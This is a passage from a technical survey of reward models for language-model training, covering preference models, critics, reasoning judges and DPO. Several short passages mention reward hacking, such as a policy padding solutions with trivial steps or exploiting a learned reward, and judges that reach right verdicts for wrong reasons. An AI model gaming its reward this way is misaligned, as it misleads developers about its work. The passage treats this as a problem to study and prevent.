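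Zhang and colleagues tested the model on artificial cycles. In one dataset, the preferred response is the one that follows instructions better in some pairs, the more honest one in others and the more helpful one in the rest, so that the preferences form a cycle. The general model predicted 100% of the choices, against 50% to 63% for Bradley–Terry. A scalar model could achieve at most 67%, because any ranking of three responses contradicts at least one of the three choices in a cycle. These results show that the model can represent cycles, but not how often they occur in real preferences.

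On ordinary preference data, the advantage was larger when the underlying language model was smaller. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with both kinds of preference model, in four settings, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the policies' answers with its own. After three rounds, the general model's policies had higher win rates in every setting, by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points. However, their answers were also longer, and after correction for length, their win rates were lower than those of the Bradley–Terry policies in all four settings.

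*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the general preference model as the reward in reinforcement learning. The method monitors training for drift and adjusts both $\beta$ and the weights on the model's dimensions to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) replaces the two-player game with a process that starts from one response and repeatedly samples another that people are more likely to prefer.

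### Whether a correct order is enough

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) distinguishes what reward a dataset yields from what makes a reward model good. Sun and colleagues answer the second question by asking what developers use the scores for. In best-of-N sampling, only the order of the scores matters. Cubing every score would change the Bradley–Terry probabilities, but the same response would still be chosen. A reward model that orders responses correctly is therefore good enough for this purpose, even if its probabilities are wrong.

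They conclude that developers can replace the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier. The classifier ignores which responses were paired. It learns to predict whether each response "won" or "lost", and its log odds serve as the score. This score estimates how likely a response is to win against a randomly chosen opponent. Any standard classifier works, including methods based on decision trees, which do not fit easily into the Bradley–Terry set-up.

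Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 runs with six language models. They used a stronger reward model in place of human annotators and varied its error rate between 5% and 38%. Each trained model then selected the best of 500 responses, and the stronger model scored that response. The classifiers generally did better, especially with noisy labels, but the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels are usually noisier than that, so the result favours the classifier in realistic conditions.

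The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, which the experiments did not test. Suppose one policy always gives a mediocre response, and another gives the best response half the time and the worst response the other half. If the worst, mediocre and best responses score 0, 1 and 2, both policies average 1. If they score 0, 1 and 10, the responses rank the same, but the second policy averages 5. The distances between scores also determine how far training moves a policy from the reference model despite the KL penalty.

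Neither approach requires the two responses in a comparison to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing across prompts, because responses to the same prompt are often too similar for annotators to judge reliably. In their calculation, the share of correct labels rises from 67% to 84% when the variance in quality increases tenfold. Comparisons across prompts improved the results in their experiments, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar. Such comparisons would also give the scores for different prompts a shared zero point. But it is unclear whether people could make them well, since they might have to decide whether a poem suits its prompt better than a proof answers a different one. The experiments used a reward model as the annotator, which can score any response, but its scores may not be comparable across prompts.

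### Separate scores for separate qualities

A choice leaves out the labeller's reasons, so Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tested whether models do better when given some relevant qualities of the response as inputs. They trained ten models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Oprea and Bâra then added four inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. All ten models improved, and the best reached 0.84. The four inputs come from the text, so the original models already had this information but had failed to learn its significance from single choices.

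A more common remedy is to predict several scores and combine them afterwards. Safe RLHF, a method that Jiang and colleagues describe, trains one model for helpfulness and another for safety. The safety model learns from comparisons and from yes/no labels of whether each response is safe. The yes/no labels push safe and unsafe responses to opposite sides of zero. If $r$ is the helpfulness score and $c$ is the safety cost, which is positive for unsafe responses, training looks for the policy with the highest average $r$ among those with an average $c$ of at most zero. In practice, it maximises

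$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]$$

and raises the weight $\lambda$ when the average cost is too high. Developers do not have to fix an exchange rate between helpfulness and safety in advance. However, a limit on the average can hide rare disasters. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49 and the policy passes.

Other models predict a score for each of several attributes. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, for example, contain ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a model trained on such ratings can output all five. Developers then combine the scores in a weighted sum, as with rubrics. The weights can be fixed or depend on the prompt. Zhong and colleagues describe ArmoRM, a model with prompt-dependent weights, in which an extra "gating" layer selects the objectives that suit the task.

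Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and 0 for correctness, and another scores 2 for both. With equal weights they tie, although the first is wrong. If the gating layer gives correctness a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2 for a programming question, the totals are 0.8 and 2.0. A weighted sum always lets a strength in one attribute make up for a weakness in another, and the total no longer shows which attribute was weak. The gating layer also has to learn its weights, typically from the same kind of pairwise choices that the separate scores were meant to improve on.

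### Scores for steps and segments

A reward model can also score parts of a response. Jiang and colleagues describe a system by Wu and others that uses three reward models for long answers. The models for relevance and factuality learn from yes/no labels on individual segments, while the model for completeness learns from comparisons of whole answers. The policy can then learn which sentence contained a false claim, whereas a single score for the whole answer would penalise every sentence alike.

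For mathematics, Lightman and others trained a model to predict whether each step of a solution is correct, using labels of positive, negative or neutral. Such a model produces a list of probabilities, and developers need a single number to rank solutions. They can multiply the probabilities, take the lowest or add them up. Pan and colleagues give the sum as the standard objective in reinforcement learning, where each step's reward arrives at the end of the step. The three rules can disagree, as in this example of a short solution and a longer one with more reliable steps:

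| Rule | 4 steps at 0.90 each | 10 steps at 0.95 each | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.66 | 0.60 | Short solution |
| Lowest step | 0.90 | 0.95 | Long solution |
| Sum | 3.6 | 9.5 | Long solution |

Multiplying the step scores penalises longer solutions even when every step is sound. Taking the lowest score does not distinguish a solution with one doubtful step from a solution with many. Adding the scores is the riskiest option for training, because a policy can raise the total by padding a solution with trivial correct steps.

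Labelling each step of a solution by hand is expensive. Zhong and colleagues describe an automatic alternative: a language model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. If 4 of 16 completions succeed, the step scores 0.25. But a wrong step can score highly if the language model tends to correct it later, and Zhong and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on these scores are worse at finding errors than language models acting as judges. Scoring only the final answer is easier and works for more kinds of tasks, but it rewards solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Zhong and colleagues conclude that step-level models are useful for choosing among finished solutions or guiding a search, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefits have not justified the extra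 computation.

### Better labels for the same model

Some of the largest recent gains for scalar models came from better data, with the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that progress in openly available reward models had stalled. Of the 20 best models on one widely used benchmark, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. Among variants of one 27-billion-parameter model, those with modified loss functions did worse on average than the original.

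They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and curated them in two stages. The first covered about one million pairs and ran through eight rounds:

1. Human annotators checked a small set of pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and run code to see whether it worked. They could consult language models but had to make the final judgement themselves.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the pairs that people had checked.
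3. They searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about. A wrong prediction brought in eight new pairs, a correct one with a probability of 0.7 brought in three, and a nearly certain one brought in one.
4. Several language models labelled the new pairs by vote, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

In the second stage, which needed no human annotators, the researchers trained another reward model only on the human-checked pairs. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. This left 26 million pairs. The filter presumably removes many wrong labels, but it may also remove sincere minority preferences, because both kinds of label disagree with the model.

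Curation mattered more than quantity. In a test with an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, but training on about 290,000 curated pairs was enough to beat the best previous open model, which was almost nine times larger. The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the larger model.

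Liu, Zeng and colleagues also measured what each part of the first round contributed. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, and showing those models human-checked examples added another 0.9. Human curation helped most, but only when the annotators had support:

| What annotators worked with | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No curation (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
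| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Most of the benefit of human labels thus came from people checking the responses. Labels made this way record which response people prefer after checking, which may not be the one they would pick at first sight. The effect is this large partly because several of the benchmarks test whether a model recognises correct answers.

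### A scalar model in a 2026 training recipe

Scalar reward models remain in use, though often for a smaller part of training than in 2022. Chang and colleagues trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. The early stages of reinforcement learning used rewards that are hard to cheat, such as checks of mathematical answers and tests of code. They used the scalar model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, only in the last stage, to make answers to open-ended requests more helpful, concise and harmless. A learned reward is especially easy to exploit, so they left it until last to give the policy less time to do so.

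In this stage, the policy wrote several responses to each of 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, and the training algorithm compared each response's score with those of the other responses to the same prompt. The policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on a benchmark of difficult user requests and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing. Results on the monitored mathematics and instruction-following tests changed by at most 1.3 points.

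The reward included a linear length penalty, because answers had grown longer in earlier stages without becoming more useful. The penalty lowered the score of an overlong response if the score was positive and did not change negative scores. Whether it applies therefore depends on where zero falls on the score scale, which Bradley–Terry training does not fix. If two answers to different prompts are equally long-winded, one can be penalized and the other not, simply because the reward model gives higher scores to one prompt's responses in general.

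Several other attempts failed. With prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse, even though this dataset had the widest average gap between chosen and rejected responses. A reward model can therefore separate the responses in a fixed dataset clearly and still be unreliable on new responses that a policy generates. Prompts with complicated instructions or tool use were also unsuitable, because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether a response met all the requirements.

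## Non-numerical explicit models: trained critics and judges that write

Written feedback can name a flaw in a response, point to it and suggest a repair, whereas a low score from a scalar reward model does not show which requirement the response missed. *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu et al., 2023) gives the example of a recipe for modelling clay that calls for "baking power". An expert commented that this ingredient was wrong, that it probably meant baking powder, and that the clay needed baking soda. With that comment, anyone can correct the recipe by changing "power" to "soda".

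Critics, which comment on a response, came first. Recent work has moved towards trained judges, largely because a program can check a judge's verdict against a preference label.

### Critics that imitate written critiques

Developers built the first critics by collecting critiques and training a language model to reproduce them. Wang, Yu and colleagues took some of their critiques from Stack Exchange and Reddit, treating a post as the question, a comment on it as the answer, and a reply to the comment as the critique. Many replies are jokes or further questions, so they looked for replies that contained phrases such as "beg to differ" or that came before an edit to the answer. To remove mistaken critiques, they kept a reply that called an answer wrong only if readers had given it more votes than the answer.

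They also paid experts to critique answers to reasoning problems, giving them a correct answer for reference. Each critique cost a quoted $8, roughly ten times as much as one comparison, so the 1,317 examples that passed checking cost about $10,500. The finished critic had 7 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, its critiques beat those of competing models 53% to 87% of the time on average. Human evaluators rated them about as good as ChatGPT's. Alpaca, one of the weaker competitors, tended to approve every answer.

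A language model can also write the training critiques. *UltraFeedback* (2023) trained a critic on 255,864 of them, each of which judges a response, identifies flaws and suggests improvements. The researchers also trained a scalar reward model from the same base model, using the scores in the dataset. Developers can therefore use a dataset like this to train either a numerical or a non-numerical model, depending only on whether they train on the scores or the critiques.

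Imitation training rewards a critic for writing text that resembles a critique, whether or not the criticism is correct or useful.

### Critics rewarded for better revisions

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, rewarded a critic for the quality of the revision its comments led to. Their critic had 770 million parameters, and it commented on the output of GPT-3, which was more than 200 times larger and which they left unchanged. Training began with imitation and continued with reinforcement learning:

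1. GPT-3 produces a first answer, for example a summary of a story.
2. The critic reads the task and the answer and writes a comment.
3. GPT-3 revises its answer in light of the comment.
4. A program measures how close the revision is to a reference answer, and this closeness is the critic's reward.

One of their tasks was to sort a list of words alphabetically. To compute the reward, they divided the number of word-level edits needed to correct the list by the length of the longer of the original and corrected lists, then subtracted the result from one. A list missing one of its four words scores 0.75, and a comment that leads GPT-3 to restore the word earns the full reward of 1.

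| Source of the comment | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (GPT-3's first answers) | 63.7% |
| Critic trained only by imitation | 38.9% |
| The fixed comment "Improve the answer." | 65.9% |
| Critic trained by imitation, then reinforcement learning | 66.1% |
| Correct comments | 75.9% |

The imitation-trained critic made GPT-3's answers much worse. It had learned from artificial mistakes, which were not necessarily the ones GPT-3 made. Reinforcement learning solved this problem, but the critic still barely beat a fixed comment that contains no information about the answer. Its advantage was clearer over several rounds of revision, where it led to up to seven further corrections, while the fixed comment sometimes led GPT-3 to scramble lists that were already right. On everyday planning tasks, word overlap with reference plans (ROUGE-1) was 15.8 with the fixed comment, 22.1 with the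 trained critic and 40.7 with human-written critiques.

For planning and summaries, the reward was ROUGE, which is a poor guide to what people prefer. The reward also depends only on whether a comment brings GPT-3's next answer closer to the reference, not on whether the comment is true or readable. Akyürek and colleagues saw little sign of the comments drifting from ordinary language, but they acknowledge that their method does not prevent it.

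### A critic for errors in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic at OpenAI to help people judge code written by ChatGPT. Contractors may struggle to check a free-form critique that makes obscure claims, or to notice an important problem that it omits. The researchers therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, describe each one, and check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description. Because they had inserted the bug themselves, they knew what a good critique should mention.

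A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and the critic, called CriticGPT, learned through reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. A numerical preference model was therefore used to train this non-numerical one. Critics trained only on critiques of unmodified code, without inserted bugs, did far worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good.

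For comparison, other contractors wrote critiques by hand. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. Evaluators preferred the model's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on errors ChatGPT had made itself. The second result better reflects practice, because inserted bugs are harder to spot than natural ones and resemble the critic's training data.

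The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second annotator reviewed the response with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second annotators rated "flawless" responses similarly poorly only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may be because the critiques persuaded reviewers, but the result suggests that many labels in the training data were wrong.

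CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Listing more problems makes a critique more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To control this balance, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest sum of its reward-model score and a bonus for each comment. Contractors who edited the critic's draft wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented problems than the critic did. The researchers did not test whether labels made with this help produce a better policy.

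### How developers use written feedback

The most direct use of a written critique is revision. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) gives a model the original response and a critique, and instructs it to improve the response as the critique suggests. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested this with two critique-writing judges and a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the editor. The original model solved 77.1% of a set of programming problems. Revision raised this to 82.3% with one judge's critiques and 87.2% with the other's. Because the editor was the same, the five-point difference reflects the critiques, but the editor's own ability may explain much of the overall gain.

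Developers can also train the policy to produce each response given the feedback on it, an approach Jiang and colleagues call preference-conditioned fine-tuning. The policy can learn from bad responses as well as good ones because the feedback distinguishes them. When it later responds to users, it is conditioned on favourable feedback.

Text can also inform a numerical score. Jiang and colleagues describe a reward model that reads a record of checks made with external tools before it scores an answer. *Text2Grad* (2025) requires each critique to quote good and poor phrases exactly from the response. A program can then find these phrases, so training can reward or penalise particular words instead of the whole answer.

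Trained judges end their text with a verdict, which a program can turn into the number that reinforcement learning needs.

### Judges that reason before they decide

A trained judge typically reads a prompt and two responses, writes out its reasoning and names the better response. During training, a program compares the verdict with the preference label and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to label the reasoning.

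The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several judgements of the same pair and compares each reward with the group's average. If six of eight verdicts are right, the average reward is 0.75. Training then makes the six correct judgements, including their reasoning, more probable and the two wrong ones less probable. If the verdicts are all right or all wrong, the group provides no training signal.

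Generative verifiers, such as the GenRM model described earlier, judge one answer at a time. Their score depends on the reasoning they write first, so judging the same answer twice can produce different scores, whereas a scalar model gives the same score every time. This variation makes a single judgement less reliable, but developers can improve accuracy by sampling several judgements and combining them.

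DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, relies on this. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained it to write its own principles for each prompt, critique every response against them, and score each response from 1 to 10. They first tested whether principles help a model without this training, Google's Gemma 2, on difficult chat comparisons. Its accuracy was 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles the researchers kept only if they led to correct scores. Good principles helped, but the model did not reliably write them unaided.

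The researchers trained the model in two stages. First, they discarded sampled judgements with wrong scores and all pairs that the model always got right, then trained it to imitate the remaining judgements. For some difficult pairs, they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, and found that the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critique. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 if the model gave the best response the highest score, with no tie, and −1 otherwise.

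DeepSeek-GRM can use more computation by producing several sets of principles and scores, and a program adds up the scores. Suppose three samples score responses A and B at 7 and 6, 5 and 6, and 8 and 5. B scores higher in the second sample, but A wins by 20 to 17 overall. Adding scores produces a finer scale, which makes ties less likely. A separate scalar model, trained to predict whether each judgement is correct, can guide how the scores are combined. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that extra samples could improve accuracy more than a larger judge, in comparisons with models of up to 671 billion parameters.

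### Trained judges against scalar models

RM-R1 and J1 are two other families of judges from 2025 that learn to reason through reinforcement learning. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected results for these judges and many scalar models, and trained their own 8-billion-parameter judge. The table pairs each judge with a scalar model of similar size and lists the judge's accuracy first. RewardBench is the most widely used of the three benchmarks, RM-Bench tests sensitivity to small differences in content when style varies, and JudgeBench tests objective correctness on hard problems.

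| Judge | Scalar model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 8B | Skywork-Reward, 8B | 85.7 / 93.1 | 73.4 / 72.1 | 42.0 / 62.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | Skywork-Reward, 27B | 88.5 / 94.3 | 72.7 / 70.0 | 69.0 / 66.5 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Skywork-Reward, 27B | 90.9 / 94.3 | 83.9 / 70.0 | – |
| J1, 70B | INF-ORM, 70B | 93.3 / 95.1 | 82.7 / 73.8 | 60.0 / 70.2 |
| Wu and colleagues, 8B | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 91.9 / 93.7 | 88.2 / 82.6 | 72.4 / 73.4 |

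Every judge does worse than its scalar counterpart on RewardBench and better on RM-Bench. Part of the reason may be that formatting reveals some of the answers in RewardBench. For example, preferred and rejected mathematical solutions lay out the final result differently, and a scalar model can learn this difference without checking the mathematics. The JudgeBench results are mixed. J1's 42.0 is below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests missing or inconsistent verdicts as well as poor judgement. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 78.8 for RM-R1 on JudgeBench, against 65.0 for a 27-billion-parameter scalar model.

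The last row is the most informative comparison because both models are built on Qwen3. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the judge scores 84.2 and Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 83.2. The judge was trained on about 20,000 examples, while Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on the 26 million curated pairs described in the previous section. Reasoning ability acquired before preference training seems to substitute for a large amount of preference data.

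Size also matters more for judges than for scalar models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that, on seven other benchmarks, RM-R1 averaged 57.6% with 7 billion parameters and 70.4% with 32 billion. Three scalar models with 8 billion parameters averaged between 65.7% and 68.7%, and one with 70 billion averaged only 71.8%. A small judge may be worse than a small scalar model, presumably because its reasoning is too unreliable to help.

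### A complete reward scheme

In practice, training rewards are often more detailed than 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti et al., 2026) describes a judge for English and Indian languages that the company Gnani.AI trained but did not release. It has 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active for each token. It reads two responses, scores each for helpfulness, and ranks them without allowing ties.

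| Part of the judgement | Reward |
|---|---|
| The ranking favours the right response | +4 |
| Error $d_r$ in the strength of the ranking | $-1.2\,H_{1.5}(d_r)$ |
| Errors $d_1$ and $d_2$ in the helpfulness scores | $-0.6\,[H_1(d_1)+H_1(d_2)]$ |
| The ranking and the scores contradict each other | −0.5 |
| No readable verdict | −8 |

$H_\delta$ is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones:

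$$H_\delta(d)=\begin{cases} d^2/2 & \text{if } |d|\le\delta\\ \delta\,(|d|-\delta/2) & \text{if } |d|>\delta\end{cases}$$

Suppose the judge favours the right response, but its ranking and one of its helpfulness scores are each off by one point. The reward is 4 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 3.1. If it favours the wrong response, with a ranking off by three points and both helpfulness scores off by two, the reward is −4.05 − 1.8 = −5.85. If the ranking and scores also contradict each other, the total falls to −6.35 but is raised to −6, the lowest reward for any readable judgement, so a readable judgement always gets a higher reward than an unreadable one. A final adjustment discourages the judge from overusing some rankings.

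In 78% of groups, all the sampled judgements favoured the same response, so a simple right-or-wrong reward would have given the judge nothing to learn from. With the error terms, a judgement with more accurate scores still gets a higher reward than the others in its group.

The judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for a judge with 235 billion parameters. Most of the lead came from the hardest comparisons, where the better response has the less appealing style. When Raj and colleagues limited the judge's output to 4,096 tokens, its JudgeBench score fell from 88.3% to 83.7%, because some judgements ended before the verdict. Another language model, Gemini Flash, supplied the preference labels for the Indian-language training data, and the researchers have not checked the judge against the preferences of people who speak these languages. Its benchmark scores therefore give little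 evidence about how well its judgements match those people's preferences.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge that guesses which of two responses is better will be right half the time. Suppose a judge finds the decisive flaw in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will reach 80% accuracy, but a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. Training rewards those guesses, and the reasoning that came before them, as much as the other correct verdicts.

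*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measures how often judges reach the correct verdict with a flawed critique. It uses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their choices, and a language model compares the main points of the judge's critique with those of the annotator's. In one example, a judge and an annotator preferred the same account of the causes of the French Revolution. The judge preferred it for its structure and called both accounts factually correct, while the annotator had rejected the other account because it contained historical errors. Critiques were flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. The mismatch was rare in mathematics because flawed reasoning seldom produces the right number by chance.

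This measurement is more accurate when the judge can compare a critique with a human one. On 49 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in distinguishing sound critiques from flawed ones was 73% without a human critique and 92% with one. GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 49% to 86%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues use a stricter measure, rationale consistency, on the same dataset. GPT-5 splits each annotator's explanation into separate concrete reasons, and the judge lists five reasons of its own. Another model matches the two lists one to one, so that a single vague reason cannot count several times. The score is the share of the human reasons that the judge recovered. In one case, the user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right response, but o3 matched three of the four human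 reasons and o3-mini matched none. The reasons from o3 included the length limit and the missing product name, while those from o3-mini included emojis and clear labels.

The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. This is compatible with the lower rates of flawed critiques above, since a critique can identify the main point and omit several others. Wang, Liu and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually describes a model that pretends to share its developers' aims, and these experiments did not involve pretence.

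Both teams also reward the quality of the reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives −1 for an invalid format, 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right one, and a bonus of up to 1 if the critique also matches the human one. Most preference datasets contain no human critiques, so a second model learns to predict the bonus from those that do, and it keeps learning as the judge changes. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed produced worse results than giving no bonus at all.

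Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the two parts, so a right verdict with no valid reasons gets a score of zero. They score the list of reasons by average precision, which gives more credit for putting the important ones first. If an annotator gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the matches are fourth and fifth in the list, the score is (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16. When they rewarded the reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

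| Measure | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, 7B judge, average of seven benchmarks | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, 14B judge, average of RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, 30B judge, same average | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, human reasons recovered (25.1% before training) | 21.1% | 37.2% |

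The 63.4% in the first row is the mean of the seven published scores; the paper reports 64.8%. The last row shows that training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% and fell to almost zero when the reward included reasons.

Judges that gave better reasons also produced better policies. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a language model with each type of judge, and it scored 69.1% on creative writing with the new judge and 62.0% with the verdict-only one. In a similar test in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the policy trained with the new judge won 52% of comparisons with the other policy and lost 39%, while writing shorter responses.

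These rewards treat the annotator's reasons as the standard, so a judge gets no credit for a real flaw that the annotator missed. Even when a judge's reasons match the annotator's, they may not have determined its verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues cite evidence that written reasoning often justifies a decision the model would have reached anyway.

### The cost of reasoning and hybrid models

Wu and colleagues' judge takes about 0.12 seconds to give an immediate verdict and 27 seconds, 230 times as long, when it writes out its reasoning first. A single processor handling one judgement at a time would need about 33 hours without reasoning, and 7,500 hours with it, to make one million judgements, the number of scores in Stiennon and colleagues' training run. Processing many judgements at once shortens both times but leaves a large gap.

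Like other pairwise models, judges that compare pairs need many comparisons. To rank 16 responses, Raj and colleagues arranged them in a ring and compared only neighbours, which takes 16 judgements instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each response is shown first once and second once, which cancels any preference the judge has for a position.

Hybrid models save time by reasoning only on uncertain cases. Wu and colleagues first train their model to answer A or B as its first token, with a Bradley–Terry loss, and then use reinforcement learning to teach it to reason whenever the word "tie" follows the prompt. For a new pair, a program looks at the probabilities of the first token. One measure of confidence is the gap between the two answers:

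$$C = |P(\text{A})-P(\text{B})|$$

The other measures how much probability goes to the tokens A and B. If both measures fall below thresholds set on the training data, the program adds "tie" and the model reasons before giving its verdict.

| Mode of the 8B model | Average accuracy | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 77.6% | 0.12 s |
| Always reasons | 84.2% | 26.1 s |
| Hybrid | 84.3% | 19.1 s |

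The hybrid keeps all the accuracy but saves only about a quarter of the time, since it still reasons on 61% of cases. The saving is 44% on RewardBench and under 10% on JudgeBench, where most cases are hard. Of the 1,523 wrong immediate verdicts that reasoning would have corrected, the program sent all but 64 on for reasoning. Wu and colleagues describe a related system that passes uncertain cases from an 8-billion-parameter reward model to the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

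On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected a wrong immediate verdict in 26% of cases but turned a right one wrong in 18%. Always choosing the better mode would give an accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 73.0% for the hybrid, so uncertainty about the first answer is only a rough guide to whether reasoning will help.

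## Implicit models: the reward contained in a trained policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy without first training a separate reward model or judge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the method from ordinary RLHF in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They started from the fact that if you know the best policy for some reward, you can work backwards from its probabilities to the reward.

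### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation begins with the usual RLHF objective, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that scores 0.1 more than another becomes about 2.7 times as probable relative to it as before. To see why no other policy does better, one can rewrite the objective for a single prompt as

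$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy is $\pi_r$.

Nobody can use this formula directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 16 billion responses of just two tokens. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

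$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term now depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then replace the optimal policy with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and take the negative logarithm of the predicted probability, as for an ordinary reward model:

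$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y_w)-r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r_{\text{implicit}}$ is the implicit reward, the first term of the previous formula with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_r$. Training needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to the two responses in each labelled pair. It requires no new responses from the policy and no reinforcement learning.

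Here is one pair partway through training, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| Response | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference model | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −48 | −52 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Rejected | −61 | −58 | −3 | −0.3 |

The gap in reward is 0.7, so the policy implies a probability of 0.67 that people prefer the chosen response, and the loss is 0.40. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model were identical, both rewards were zero, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69. Each update raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The update's weight equals $\beta$ times one minus the predicted probability, and for this pair the weight is 0.033. If the two rewards were swapped, the weight would be twice as large. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause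 the language model to degenerate.

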